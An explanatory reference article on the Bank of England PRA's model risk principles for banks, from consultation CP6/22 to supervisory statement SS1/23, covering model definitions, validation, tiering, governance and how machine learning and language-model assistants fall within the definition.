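# The Bank of England's model risk principles for banks, from consultation CP6/22 to SS1/23

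## Why the PRA consulted in 2022 and what it proposed

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms. It began work in April 2013, following the global financial crisis (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023). On 21 June 2022 it published a consultation paper on how banks should manage model risk, CP6/22, *Model risk management principles for banks* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2022). Model risk is the harm that can follow when a model contains errors, or when people rely on its output for decisions it cannot support. The paper came with a draft supervisory statement, and the PRA accepted responses until 21 October.

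A supervisory statement has less force than a rule. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes such statements as flexible frameworks that set out what it expects of firms, and it puts absolute requirements in its Rulebook. A bank that departs from a statement has not necessarily broken a rule, but it has to judge whether it meets the expectations, and its supervisors will form their own view.

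### What bank models do and how banks check them

Banks use models to price loans, value trades, forecast losses and work out how much capital they need. A model takes in data and estimates something that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying.

Suppose a bank has lent £10 billion in mortgages and would lose 25% of the amount owed on any loan that defaulted. Its model estimates a 0.5% chance of default within a year, but the true figure is 1%. The bank therefore expects to lose £12.5 million a year instead of £25 million. It also holds too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses worse than expected. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach is the international standard for banks that use their own credit models. Its mortgage formula estimates the losses in an exceptionally bad year and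 subtracts the expected losses. For these mortgages, the formula gives a minimum capital requirement of about £156 million using the model's estimate and £251 million using the true figure, before any buffers. The bank is £95 million short, but its own reports don't show the shortfall.

A bank needs permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to use its own estimates in this way. Without it, the bank applies fixed risk weights from the rules. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) list three kinds of permission: for credit risk, as in the mortgage example; for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move; and for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay. In this reference, an "internal model firm" is a firm with any of these permissions.

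Validation means checks on a model by people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval. In the draft statement in its *Appendices to CP6/22* (2022), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) divides validation into three activities. Validators review whether the model's theory and design suit its purpose, verify that the bank has implemented it as intended, and keep testing whether it still performs. In the mortgage example, validators comparing forecast with actual defaults would in time find twice as many as the model had predicted. They might find the reason in the data, for instance that the developers had used only years of low unemployment.

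A large bank cannot check all its models equally closely, so it sorts them into tiers by importance and complexity. A model's tier determines how often and how thoroughly validators examine it. A model used for £10 billion of mortgages would be in a high tier.

When a bank knows that a model misses something, it may change the output without waiting for a new model, which is called a post-model adjustment. The mortgage lender might add £10 million to its forecast losses because it expects unemployment to rise in a way the model's data never captured. Such adjustments often rest on expert judgement and can raise or lower an estimate.

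### The American precedent and the PRA's evidence

Most of these ideas were already in American guidance. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7 after the number of its covering letter. Earlier OCC guidance had concentrated on validation. SR 11-7 also covered how banks build, use and govern their models, and identified error and misuse as the two sources of model risk. A sound model can do damage if a bank applies it to a product or market it wasn't designed for.

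Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. The two agencies thought this required incentives, competence and influence within the bank. They did not trust a model's users to provide it, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. This is a significant concern with capital models, because a model that underestimates the requirement lets the bank hold less capital.

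The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had already consulted on a narrower class of models in *Model risk management principles for stress testing* (2017), which cited SR 11-7 among its precedents. In a stress test, banks estimate what they would lose in a hypothetical severe downturn, and the Bank of England ran such a test on the largest banks every year. The final version, published in 2018 as SS3/18, took effect on 1 June that year. It set out four principles, covering model identification, governance, development and validation. Each bank wrote its own definition of a model. Each also had to assess its own practices and report the result in the documents in which it justifies its capital to the PRA.

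Bank of England staff assessed the large banks against SS3/18 in the 2018 stress test. The Bank's *Effectiveness of stress-testing model risk management* (2018) reported that some had made good progress, but most banks' boards did not yet adequately understand the limitations of their key models, or how much uncertainty in those models could affect the results. At most banks, judgement had also materially changed the modelled results in key areas. The review is good evidence about boards, though it came only months after the principles took effect. By June 2022 it was more than three years old, and the PRA cited no later review that would show whether SS3/18 had helped.

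More recent evidence came from loan-loss accounting. Since 2018 the standard IFRS 9 has required banks to record expected losses on loans before borrowers default, and banks estimate those losses with models. In September 2021 Victoria Saporta, then the PRA's executive director for prudential policy, sent banks' finance chiefs *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, a letter on their auditors' findings. She wrote that the models' performance had deteriorated in 2020 and that banks' controls had generally failed to reveal the full extent of the decline (Saporta, 2021). Banks relied on post-model adjustments to compensate. In June 2020 these lowered modelled losses by about 9% on average. A year later they raised them by about 21%, with figures for individual banks ranging from 7% to 78%.

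The pandemic caused part of this. Government support prevented many defaults that would normally have happened, and the models had not been built on data from anything like it. But Saporta found that the most significant gaps in model risk management were similar to those of the year before. Banks still did not validate all their material models and data, and they monitored performance largely on data from benign conditions. Some had put off independent reviews so that their staff could calculate adjustments. Few had analysed why their models were producing implausibly low losses, which made it hard to tell a temporary distortion in the data from a lasting fault in the model.

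The PRA also reported finding poor model risk management in banks' applications for permission to use internal models. It gave no numbers and described no cases, so outsiders could not judge how common or serious the failings were.

Machine learning gave the PRA another reason to look beyond stress tests. The Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum, a group of practitioners and academics that the Bank had convened with the Financial Conduct Authority, devoted its third meeting, on 15 June 2021, to model risk. According to the minutes, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021), co-chair Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that existing guidance, including SS3/18, suited static models and might fit poorly with AI models, which change more.

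Members agreed that complexity was the main difficulty. One said that development teams sometimes simplify a model's code before handing it to reviewers, who then cannot reproduce the model the bank uses. Several wanted banks to run a simpler "challenger" model alongside a complex one, to see whether the complexity was justified. They debated whether AI needed its own guidance, and noted that the dominant view across jurisdictions was that regulators could improve existing frameworks. The PRA took that approach in CP6/22, proposing one set of principles for all models and asking respondents whether it was adequate for AI.

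### The five principles

The proposals covered all UK-incorporated banks and building societies and PRA-supervised investment firms, with lighter treatment for small domestic banks. They excluded credit unions, insurers and the UK branches of foreign banks. The draft contained five principles, most with several sub-principles.

Principle 1 concerns identifying models and ranking their risk. SS3/18 had let each bank decide what counted as a model, but the PRA now proposed a single broad definition. Each bank would keep a firm-wide inventory of its models that recorded, among other things, each model's intended and actual use. A bank should then be able to see from its inventory if, for example, it had begun to price business loans with a model built for mortgages.

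Under Principle 2, on governance, the board would decide how much model risk the bank was willing to accept. Directors would have to challenge the outputs of the most important models and understand where those models stop working. These proposals address almost every point in the 2018 finding about boards.

Under Principle 3, on development and use, developers would test a model against actual outcomes from various economic conditions and against plausible future scenarios to establish the limits within which it performs acceptably. The mortgage model in the example would have had trouble passing these tests because it was built only on data from good years.

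Principle 4 would require independent validation. Internal model firms would have to show that validators and developers report to different managers. Other banks would not need separate reporting lines if an independent party, such as internal audit, regularly reviewed how well validation worked.

Principle 5 had no separate counterpart in SS3/18. It covered what a bank does when a model underperforms, mainly the use of post-model adjustments. Decision-makers would see results with and without the adjustment, and a bank that kept making the same correction would have to consider whether the model was at fault. The PRA probably gave the subject its own principle because of the swings of 2020 and 2021.

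The most far-reaching proposal under Principle 2 was that every bank give one senior manager responsibility for its whole framework of model risk management. This person would be one of the senior managers whom UK regulation makes personally accountable for defined parts of a firm's business, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. The PRA suggested that in many cases this would be the chief risk officer. Its reasoning was that models are spread across a bank, so without such a person nobody would be accountable for all of them. The owners and users of individual models would keep their own duties.

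The statement was to take effect 12 months after its final publication. By then each bank would have assessed itself against the principles and drawn up plans to fix any shortcomings, though the PRA did not ask for all the fixes to be complete. Banks would repeat the assessment at least once a year and report the findings to their boards. They would send the documents to the PRA only if asked.

### Whether the benefits justified the costs

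The PRA's cost-benefit analysis is six short paragraphs long and gives no monetary figure for costs or benefits. The law did not clearly require one. The list of statutory duties in the PRA's appendices includes an estimate of costs and benefits only "if reasonable", and the PRA has lighter obligations when it consults on expectations than when it consults on rules. Still, the PRA did not explain why an estimate would have been unreasonable, and it could have asked a sample of banks what their existing frameworks cost to run.

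CP6/22 acknowledged that banks without a framework would face the largest costs, but said many banks already had parts of one, because of internal model approvals or because they had to follow SR 11-7 in the United States. It expected the year's lead time to ease the burden. The PRA reasoned that better control of models would lead to better models, and these to better decisions and pricing. Banks would also be less likely to build up risk without knowing it, which could make future crises rarer and milder.

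In the mortgage example, a competent validator would find a £95 million shortfall in the bank's capital, and a validation team costs far less than that. But a capital shortfall is not a loss, and the PRA gave no indication of how often models produce errors this large or how many of them banks would catch by following its principles. A bank that already follows SR 11-7 would also have little to pay and little to gain, so most of the cost and most of the improvement would fall to banks without an existing framework.

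The evidence was thinnest for smaller banks. The 2018 review covered participants in the annual stress test. The findings on IFRS 9 came from firms whose auditors report to the PRA in writing, and the remaining evidence came from banks that had or were seeking permission to use internal models. None of it directly covered a medium-sized lender that used standard risk weights and a modest number of models, yet the draft would have applied to that lender too. The PRA had a good case for stronger expectations of large banks, but a much weaker one for extending nearly all of them to other banks.

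CP6/22 also argued that the new principles would apply alongside existing expectations without replacing them. For internal model firms, this meant assessing their stress-test models under SS3/18 and then all their models under the new statement. The Prudential Regulation Authority ended the overlap for those firms in *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), calling it duplicative and of limited additional value to supervisors.

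The other was consistency with the United States, which mattered to banks that work in both countries. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* withdrew SR 11-7 in April 2026. Its replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative and agentic AI. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to comply with it. An international bank can no longer count on one framework to satisfy both regulators.

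## What counts as a model, and how AI came within the definition

British and American supervisors also disagree about which systems are models. Under SS1/23, the PRA's final statement of May 2023, a bank that classes a system as a model adds it to its inventory, gives it a tier and validates it, but can treat other calculation tools less strictly. The PRA relied on its broad definition of a model to cover AI.

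### The definition in Principle 1.1

Principle 1.1(a) of SS1/23 defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into output. The inputs can be numbers, qualitative information or expert judgement, and the output can be quantitative or qualitative. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects every bank within the scope of SS1/23 to adopt this definition.

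The words "method, system, or approach" mean that a model need not be a single formula or computer program. If a bank prices mortgages by combining a default forecast, a house-price forecast and some manual corrections, the combination could count as a model, and so could each forecast.

Because the definition refers to theories, techniques and assumptions, it excludes, say, a database that only stores and retrieves customers' records. It also covers machine learning, in which software finds relationships in data without a programmer specifying them. A machine-learned credit score may contain no economic theory of why people default, but its developers use statistical techniques and assume that the patterns in past loans will hold for new ones.

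Expert judgement can be an input to a model. For example, analysts might rate each country's political stability from 1 to 5, and a formula might combine their ratings with economic data. A qualitative output might be a label such as "high risk", the name of a product or a paragraph of text.

In the background paragraphs of SS1/23, the PRA gives "model" a narrower meaning than the literal definition, which could cover a spreadsheet that multiplies two numbers because multiplication is a mathematical technique. The PRA describes models as a subset of "quantitative methods", which also include calculators and tools that staff build for themselves. A model's outputs are estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, so they are inherently uncertain. A bank should test any quantitative method for correct implementation and use. For a model, it should also check that the output suits the decision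 and that the assumptions are valid in that setting.

Principle 1.1(b) covers deterministic methods, which follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. If such a method is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of the model risk framework to it, even though it is not a model. For deterministic methods in general, Principle 1.1(c) sets a lower expectation of sound and clearly documented controls.

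Principle 1.1 is the same in the draft and the final statement, apart from a comma. The Prudential Regulation Authority's April 2026 amendments to SS1/23 did not change it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) did change a footnote defining the use of a model. The draft defined it as using the model's output as "a key basis" for informing business decisions, which the final statement shortened to "a basis". Suppose a loan officer considers a computer-generated score along with the applicant's accounts and the notes of a meeting. Under the draft, the bank could have argued that the score was not a key basis for the decision. The final wording leaves less room for that argument. Since the PRA counts almost any operational or strategic choice as a business decision, the change could bring many tools that only assist staff within the definition.

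The PRA may not have intended this. Another paragraph of the draft already described model users as people who rely on a model's outputs as "a basis" for decisions, so deleting "key" made the two passages consistent. The PRA also did not mention the deletion in its summary of the main changes.

### American and Japanese definitions

The first part of the PRA's definition follows SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), almost word for word. Under SR 11-7, a model turns input data into "quantitative estimates", which the PRA changed to "output". The American agencies counted methods that used qualitative inputs or expert judgement as models only if their output was quantitative. They expected banks to have a rigorous control process for more qualitative approaches, but did not treat these as models.

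The PRA had a precedent for the wider wording in the Financial Services Agency of Japan's *Principles for Model Risk Management* (2021), published seven months before CP6/22. The Japanese principles define a model as a quantitative process, or a system of such processes, that applies theories and assumptions to data. Its outputs may be "estimates, forecasts, scores or classification", and either inputs or outputs may be wholly qualitative. A system that sorts customers into groups therefore counts as a model. The principles apply only to systemically important banks and to certain subsidiaries of foreign ones.

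The Japanese agency also suggested that the units that own or use models would typically identify candidates, and a separate control function would judge whether each one was a model. The PRA expects a bank's policies to cover the definition but does not say who should decide borderline cases. This is a weakness because a developer who wants to avoid validation has a reason to call a model something else.

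The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 defines a model more narrowly. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies limited the term to "complex" quantitative methods and kept the condition that these methods produce quantitative estimates. They excluded simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

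Most machine learning stays within the American guidance. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank is to determine the controls for them through its own risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these two types. The OCC (2026) has also written a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes a part on extending model risk management.

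### Qualitative output and complex rules

Several respondents to CP6/22 noticed that the PRA had gone further than SR 11-7 and asked why it had included qualitative output. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's policy statement answering the responses, explains that the PRA wanted to cover recommendation systems in client services and other AI or machine learning with qualitative output. Its examples are models that find relevant content for users or recommend further products to consumers. It adds that a number of regulators abroad had broadened their definitions since 2011, though it cites only Japan's.

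The wider wording closes a gap. Suppose a system estimates a 3% chance that a customer will accept one credit card and a 5% chance for another, then displays only the name of the second card. Under a definition limited to quantitative output, a bank could argue that the system is not a model because its output is a name. Yet the system would make the same calculation, and could make the same errors, if it displayed the percentages instead.

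Recommendation systems are a less obvious concern for a regulator of banks' safety and soundness, because a bad recommendation usually hurts the customer first. The PRA did not explain how one would threaten the bank. But its definition of model risk includes breaches of the law and damage to reputation, and selling unsuitable products to thousands of customers could lead to both.

Several respondents also worried that Principle 1.1(b), read broadly, could cover calculations that banks do not normally regard as models, and they asked which methods the PRA had in mind. The PRA gave two examples of highly complex systems that could materially affect a bank's finances: electronic trading systems made up of many interdependent components, and systems for detecting financial crime or money laundering.

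The examples help only partly. The PRA said that an electronic trading system "may constitute a model", and that some automated systems for monitoring transactions may involve modelling. Either kind of system could therefore fall under Principle 1.1(a) instead, and the bank would then have to apply the whole framework. The PRA gave no threshold for complexity or materiality, so two banks with similar systems could reasonably reach different answers.

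### Five systems under the definition

The table applies the definition to five systems that a bank might use. The PRA has answered directly for only some of them.

| System | Treatment under SS1/23 | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned credit score | Model | Inference from the wording |
| Product recommender | Model | PRA, in PS6/23 |
| Rule-based transaction monitor | Not a model if purely rule-based, but a candidate for Principle 1.1(b) | PRA names this type of system; the treatment of a particular one is inference |
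| Interest spreadsheet | Not a model; ordinary controls apply | Inference from the background paragraphs |
| Language-model assistant | Model, at least where its output informs business decisions | Inference, with support from PS6/23 |

The credit score is the easiest case to classify. Software trained on past loans produces an uncertain estimate of an applicant's chance of default. The score would be a model under the Japanese definition and SR 11-7, and normally under the American guidance of 2026 too.

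How the principles apply to the transaction monitor depends largely on how the bank built it. A single rule that flags any customer who pays in more than £9,000 in cash three times in a week is deterministic and simple. Several hundred interacting rules that together determine which payments investigators see are probably complex enough for Principle 1.1(b). If the bank sets the thresholds by statistical analysis of past cases, the system starts to resemble a model in its own right.

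A spreadsheet calculates a month's interest on a £200,000 loan at 4.8% a year as £800. The loan contract fixes the balance and the rate, so the result is not an estimate. The bank needs to check the formula, but it has no forecast to compare with later events. If an analyst adds an assumption that 10% of borrowers will repay early each year and uses the spreadsheet to forecast the bank's income, the result is an uncertain estimate and the spreadsheet has probably become a model.

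A language model generates text by repeatedly calculating the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. This is a quantitative method that uses statistical techniques, and both its input and its output can be qualitative. The PRA said in 2023 that it meant to cover AI with qualitative output, and it did not limit this to recommendations. A bank would therefore have a weak argument that a language model falls outside the definition because a summary or a draft letter is not an estimate, forecast, prediction or projection.

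How staff use the assistant also matters. Its output informs no business decision when it corrects the spelling in an email, but if a loan officer has it summarise a company's accounts, the summary becomes a basis for lending, though perhaps not the key basis. A summary that omits a large debt could lead the bank to lend too much. The footnote's missing word may therefore matter more for language models than for the conventional models banks had in mind in 2022.

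An assistant with many uses is also hard to record in the inventory. Both the inventory and validation depend on what a bank uses a model for, which suggests that the bank should assess each important use separately, even when the same language model underlies them all. In *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, Xiao (2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose tools.

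### Whether the principles are enough for AI

In CP6/22, the PRA asked one direct question about AI, which was whether the principles were insufficient in any part of the framework for managing the risks of AI or machine-learning models. Of the 26 responses to the consultation, 11 answered this question. The PRA reported broad agreement that the principles were sufficient, but did not say how many of the 11 agreed. Respondents also named five areas in which AI could make familiar risks worse or need more care.

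The answers are modest evidence because more than half of respondents did not address the question, and banks had some reason to favour general principles over additional requirements for AI. The consultation also closed nearly six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so respondents were probably thinking mainly of credit scoring, fraud detection and similar systems.

The PRA dealt with the five concerns through general provisions. Deloitte's *From principle to practice* pointed out that the supervisory statement does not specifically refer to AI or machine learning. The web page that introduces the statement, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), does mention both, and describes the principles as applying to models "regardless of technology". A bank's staff therefore have to work out for themselves which provisions matter most for AI.

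The respondents' most familiar concern was that how an AI model works and reaches its outputs can be hard to explain. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) distinguishes interpretability (how easily someone can predict what a model will do) from explainability (how well people can understand its workings in non-technical terms). A bank may consider both when it assesses a model's complexity for tiering, particularly if the technology is new. One respondent had suggested practical examples. The PRA defined both terms in footnotes but gave no example of how to measure either quality or of how much explanation is enough.

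Several respondents raised fairness and bias, which can harm customers and a bank's reputation. The provisions on this point are firmer. Developers should show that their data represent the customers or assets for which the bank will use the model, and ensure that the data contain no "inappropriate bias". If a lender trained a credit score on loans to salaried employees and then used it for the self-employed, it would have to assess the effect and reflect the extra uncertainty in the model's tier. But the PRA did not say which biases are inappropriate or how to test for them. A model can predict defaults accurately and still treat a group of customers unfairly, so a validator who checks only accuracy could miss the problem.

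Some AI models change frequently by design, which makes them harder to oversee. SS1/23 covers models that "adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously", and developers should retest them when the changes become material over time. Respondents also thought monitoring becomes more important as models grow more complex. The PRA expects banks to monitor every model against thresholds for acceptable performance. For a credit score, a bank can compare predicted with actual defaults. There is no equally obvious measure for a language model's summaries, so the bank would have to devise one, perhaps by having staff check a sample against the original documents.

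Respondents also wanted closer collaboration across the firm, because AI systems often involve a bank's data, modelling and technology teams at once. The firm-wide inventory and the accountable senior manager should help with this. SS1/23 also provides for clear responsibility for data quality where models use a lot of data, and for banks to record unstructured data, such as social media posts, in the inventory.

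The principles apply to one bank at a time, and none of the five concerns covers the risk that many banks could make the same mistake because they rely on similar models. One bank's inventory would not show that other banks use the same models. The actuaries' professional body, the IFoA (2022), warned in its response to CP6/22 that checking models against industry benchmarks could lead many firms to rely on the same or similar ones. The IFoA was writing about models in general, but the problem could be more serious if many banks build their tools on the same few language models.

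The PRA also gathered views through DP5/22, a discussion paper on AI and machine learning. It published the paper with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, on 11 October 2022, while CP6/22 was still open. The Bank of England later said the paper's purpose was to seek views on whether existing regulation was sufficient for the risks of AI. The discussion closed on 10 February 2023 (FCA, 2023), and the authorities published their feedback on 26 October.

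PwC's *Regulators assess AI discussion paper feedback* reports that DP5/22 drew 54 responses from a wider group that included technology providers and consumer associations as well as banks, with no significant divergence between sectors. Linklaters' *UK regulators sum up industry views on AI in financial services* (2023) notes that respondents saw no need for a regulatory definition of AI. That view fits the PRA's decision to define models but not AI.

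The Bank of England's feedback statement, *FS2/23* (2023), reported answers on model risk that closely matched those to CP6/22. Respondents considered the PRA's principles sufficient for AI, but thought that some areas could be strengthened or clarified. Like the earlier respondents, they wanted data management and model risk teams to work more closely together. This agreement gives some support to the 11 earlier answers, though the two consultations overlapped and some firms may have responded to both.

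The PRA published SS1/23 in May 2023, before it had fully analysed the responses to DP5/22. It relied on an initial reading of them and said that the completed analysis would inform any further policy. The feedback statement published that October contained no policy proposals, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes feedback statement on artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) noted. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 without the additional guidance on AI that respondents to both papers had suggested.

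## What respondents objected to and how the final policy changed

CP6/22 covered every bank and building society incorporated in the UK. SS1/23 covers only internal model firms, which have permission to calculate capital with their own models. This narrower scope was the largest change after the consultation, and in PS6/23 the PRA did not attribute the idea to any of the 26 respondents. The PRA's other changes mostly loosened or clarified individual provisions.

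### The narrower scope

The draft gave lighter treatment to a "simpler-regime firm", the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) working term in 2022 for a small domestic bank. Such a firm would have applied Principle 1 in full, listing and tiering its models as a large bank does. It would have needed only the basics of Principle 2, chiefly a board-approved policy, an accountable senior manager, written procedures and periodic checks by internal audit. Principles 3 to 5, on development, validation and the handling of weak models, would have applied only to models that were both complex and material to business decisions. For those models, the firm could have aimed for each principle's general outcome and used the detailed sub-principles only where it needed them. The PRA's *CP6/22* (2022) predicted that a small firm would have few or no such models.

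Most respondents welcomed the link to the simpler-regime definition. But the PRA had not finished that definition by May 2023, and gave this as its reason for limiting SS1/23 to internal model firms. That reason makes sense for small banks, whose treatment depended on the definition, but is less convincing for larger banks that use standard risk weights. Some of these would have been too big for lighter rules under any likely definition, so the PRA could have included them straight away.

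As a result, coverage depends on a bank's permissions, not on how heavily it relies on models. A lender could use machine learning for every loan decision and still fall outside SS1/23 because it uses standard risk weights. A bank with permission to use one internal mortgage model is expected to apply the principles to all its models, including those unrelated to capital.

The change also removed much of the policy's likely cost, and probably much of its benefit, because banks without an existing framework would have borne most of the cost and gained most of the benefit.

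Other firms still have duties. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) pointed to Fundamental Rule 5 in its Rulebook, which requires effective risk management, and wrote that firms of any size should manage model risk like any other risk. The rule is binding, but it does not require a bank to keep a model inventory or validate its models. More specific expectations cover some types of model. For example, the PRA confirmed in April 2026 that firms without internal models still assess their stress-testing models against SS3/18.

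### A building society with 30 models

Suppose a building society has 30 models, two of which are both material and complex. The table compares what the PRA would have expected of the society under the draft, if it qualified as a simpler-regime firm, with what the PRA expects under SS1/23.

| | Draft, simpler-regime firm | SS1/23, no internal model permission | SS1/23, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
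| Models to list and tier | 30 | None | 30 |
| Models under Principles 3 to 5 | 2 | None | 30, with effort varying by tier |
| Senior manager accountable for model risk | Yes | Not under SS1/23 | Yes |
| Self-assessment | Once, then possibly less than yearly | Stress-testing models only, under SS3/18 | At least yearly |

In its *BSA response to PRA CP 6/22*, the Building Societies Association (2022), a trade body, objected that societies would have to examine every tool they used to establish which ones were models. A society with 30 models among 400 spreadsheets, calculators and other tools would have to examine all 400. The association supported the lighter treatment of small firms but wanted that treatment to extend to Principle 1. It feared that boards and outsourced internal auditors would class simple tools as models "just to be on the safe side", and that the important models would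 then get less attention.

ICAEW (2022), the chartered accountants' professional body, came close to the opposite view in *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*. It thought auditors might benefit if more or all of the framework applied to small banks that use models to forecast loan losses under the accounting standard IFRS 9, since those models are probably material to the banks' accounts. The concern is reasonable, because if a small lender's model underestimates loan losses by £5 million, its reported profit before tax is £5 million too high, whether or not supervisors consider the model complex.

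In PS6/23 the PRA reported the general worry that the policy could cover tools not normally classed as models. It did not mention the building societies' objection to applying Principle 1 in full to small firms, or ICAEW's argument. The PRA's change of scope met the societies' objection, at least for those without internal models, but did not address ICAEW's argument.

### The promise to return to other firms

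In PS6/23 the PRA promised an update on all other firms once it had finalised the definition of a simpler-regime firm, now called a Small Domestic Deposit Taker. According to the PRA's *Strong and Simple Framework*, it finalised the criteria in policy statement PS15/23. The PRA's *SoP2/23* (2023), on how it operates the regime, first appeared on 5 December 2023. The PRA had therefore finalised the definition more than five months before SS1/23 took effect.

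The Prudential Regulation Authority later completed the small-firm regime. Its *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026) set out the final capital rules in January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pithia, Parmar and Ebienang, *Basel 3.1 and SDDT regimes*).

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) appears not to have published the promised update as of December 2026. Its *LIAF01/26* (2026), published on 23 April, comes closest. It confirms that "all other firms" should continue to report on their stress-testing models under SS3/18, but does not say whether the PRA still intends to extend SS1/23.

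Some advisers had expected the PRA to introduce a version for small firms. The Chartered IIA's *New model risk management rules inc. simpler regime firms*, a note for internal auditors, predicted a "phase two" with a proportionate version and advised small firms to start preparing. The PRA has not introduced one, though a small bank that took this advice may have better control of its models.

### Tiers and minimum standards

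The PRA wants even internal model firms to concentrate on their most important models, so each model's tier reflects its materiality and complexity.

Seven respondents found the draft's approach to tiering too prescriptive. Principle 1.3(c) gave what appeared to be a complete list of factors in a model's complexity, including its data, its method and how often the bank uses it. Under the draft, banks "should" also consider unstructured data, interpretability, explainability and possible bias where necessary, particularly with new technology. Respondents thought so many factors could make the system hard to understand.

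The PRA still expects at least one measure of complexity, but the final text turned the list of complexity factors into examples and changed "should" to "may". This gives banks useful freedom with conventional models. The drawback is that a bank can leave explainability out of its tiering even for a machine-learning model, although the background paragraphs of SS1/23 still associate hard-to-explain models with higher risk.

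Respondents also argued that many sub-principles seemed to apply equally to every model, which undermined the idea of tiers. They asked for a minimum frequency and depth of validation for models in the lowest tier. The PRA refused because it considered that the right approach varies by firm, model and type of risk, and that setting a minimum would be "unduly prescriptive".

Banks asked for a clear minimum frequency for revalidating models, which would protect them if they chose to revalidate less often. Suppose a bank has 500 low-tier models. Validating each one every three years takes about 167 validations a year, while doing so every five years takes 100. If the official minimum were once every five years, the bank could choose that cheaper schedule with confidence. Without a minimum, it has to justify the choice to its supervisors, who may disagree. It still can't skip revalidation altogether,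 because Principle 4.5 provides for regular revalidation at a frequency consistent with each model's tier.

### Boards and the accountable senior manager

Respondents agreed that one senior manager should be accountable for the model risk framework, and that the chief risk officer would usually be the best choice. But banks separate the business units that build and use models from the risk function that checks them, and respondents objected that the draft seemed to make one person responsible for both. It listed "independent validation" among the manager's possible duties, which suggested that the manager might carry it out.

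The final Principle 2.2 gives the senior manager the duty of "ensuring independent validation" and overall responsibility for the framework, instead of for "the management of model risk". The PRA also changed "SMF" (senior management function) to "SMF(s)", so a bank can appoint more than one person. Those appointed may delegate tasks but remain accountable.

Sharing the role could weaken the proposal, which was meant to make one person answerable for all of a bank's models. If a bank appoints both its chief risk officer and its finance chief, each could assume the other is overseeing a model that both departments use. The final wording is also awkward because it still describes the SMF(s) as "the most senior individual" responsible for the risks. A bank that appoints two people would be wise to record exactly what each is responsible for.

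The PRA conceded much less on boards. Respondents called the expectations in Principle 2.1 unrealistic and thought they would place model risk above other risks. The PRA replied that these expectations matched its existing ones for boards, as well as American ones, and it did not change the substance of the text.

The PRA's explanation of the board's role in PS6/23 is less demanding than the text of SS1/23. The PRA wrote there that a board may work through a committee and leave the running of the framework to executives, and that directors need a "general understanding" of model risk. Under Principle 2.1(e) of SS1/23, the board should still challenge the outputs of the most material models and understand their limitations. The PRA had good reason to keep the stricter wording, because the 2018 review of stress-testing models had found that board involvement and understanding needed substantial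 improvement in some cases.

### Models from parent companies and vendors

Some banks use models that their parent built and validated, and respondents asked whether the subsidiary could rely on that work. The draft set three conditions for using such a model but did not address this. In the final Principle 2.6(c), the Prudential Regulation Authority allows a subsidiary to rely on the parent's validation under the same conditions. The parent must have standards in line with SS1/23, the data and assumptions must suit the subsidiary, and the validation must be thorough enough for how important the model is to the subsidiary alone.

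The last condition can be the hardest to meet. A group with £500 billion of assets might reasonably put a model for £1 billion of car loans in a low tier and check it lightly, because the loans are only 0.2% of its assets. But if the loans belong to a subsidiary with £2 billion of assets, they are half of the subsidiary's balance sheet, and a light check is not enough.

A footnote defines the parent group as a UK group. Read literally, this excludes the UK subsidiary of an American bank from the concession for parent-group models, so the subsidiary might have to treat its parent's model like any other externally developed model.

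The PRA confirmed that the principles apply to the overseas branches and subsidiaries of UK banking groups. ICAEW had also asked about insurance businesses within banking groups, which are included in the group's accounts but not in the group that supervisors consider when they set a bank's capital. PS6/23 does not answer this question.

Under Principle 3.5(a), a bank's documentation should allow an outside expert to reproduce the model's results. Respondents pointed out that this would not always be possible for a vendor's model, whose workings the vendor may keep secret. The PRA agreed that vendors do not have to disclose proprietary information, and added that their documentation need only be enough for the bank to validate its own use of the model.

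A bank that buys credit scores, for instance, can compare them with its own customers' defaults without knowing the formula. But the PRA kept a stricter provision, Principle 2.6(b), under which a bank should satisfy itself that the vendor's model has passed validation to the bank's own standards. This could be difficult if the vendor discloses little, so the concession on documents solves only part of the problem.

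### Models that recalibrate themselves

Some models update their own parameters as new data arrive. Under the draft's Principle 3.3(d), these models would have rerun their performance tests automatically at every update. Some respondents said this would take too much computing power, especially for algorithmic trading and other pricing models. A trading model that recalibrates every minute of an eight-hour day would need 480 rounds of tests a day.

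The PRA dropped the automatic tests for self-updating models and merged the provision with the one on model changes. Developers should now test a self-updating model when it has changed materially "over a period of time", even if no single update was material.

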